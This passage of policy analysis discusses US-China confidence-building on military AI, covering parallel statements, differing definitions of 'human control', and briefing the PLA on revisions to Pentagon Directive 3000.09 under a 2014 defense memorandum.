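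Parallel statements let each government announce a promise in its own name without appearing to give in to the other. The two governments' readouts from Lima, which followed a 2022 American nuclear commitment, are a precedent. But the Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries show how differently experts can understand "human control". Officials could reduce this problem by first agreeing on a few examples, such as whether an operator who releases a swarm must also approve each target.

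Briefing the other side before publishing a policy change is useful. The Pentagon's overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09 is an obvious opportunity to do this and prevent the kind of misreading that Patell and Guest warned about. An official could explain the changes to the PLA, which would only have to listen. The Pentagon could brief allies first to avoid offending them.

The 2014 memorandum allows such briefings before or at the time of publication. It also provides for a yearly meeting led by colonels or civilians of similar rank, and the two ministries agree on the agenda at least two weeks ahead. The Pentagon could propose discussing the directive, but the PLA could again keep AI off the agenda.
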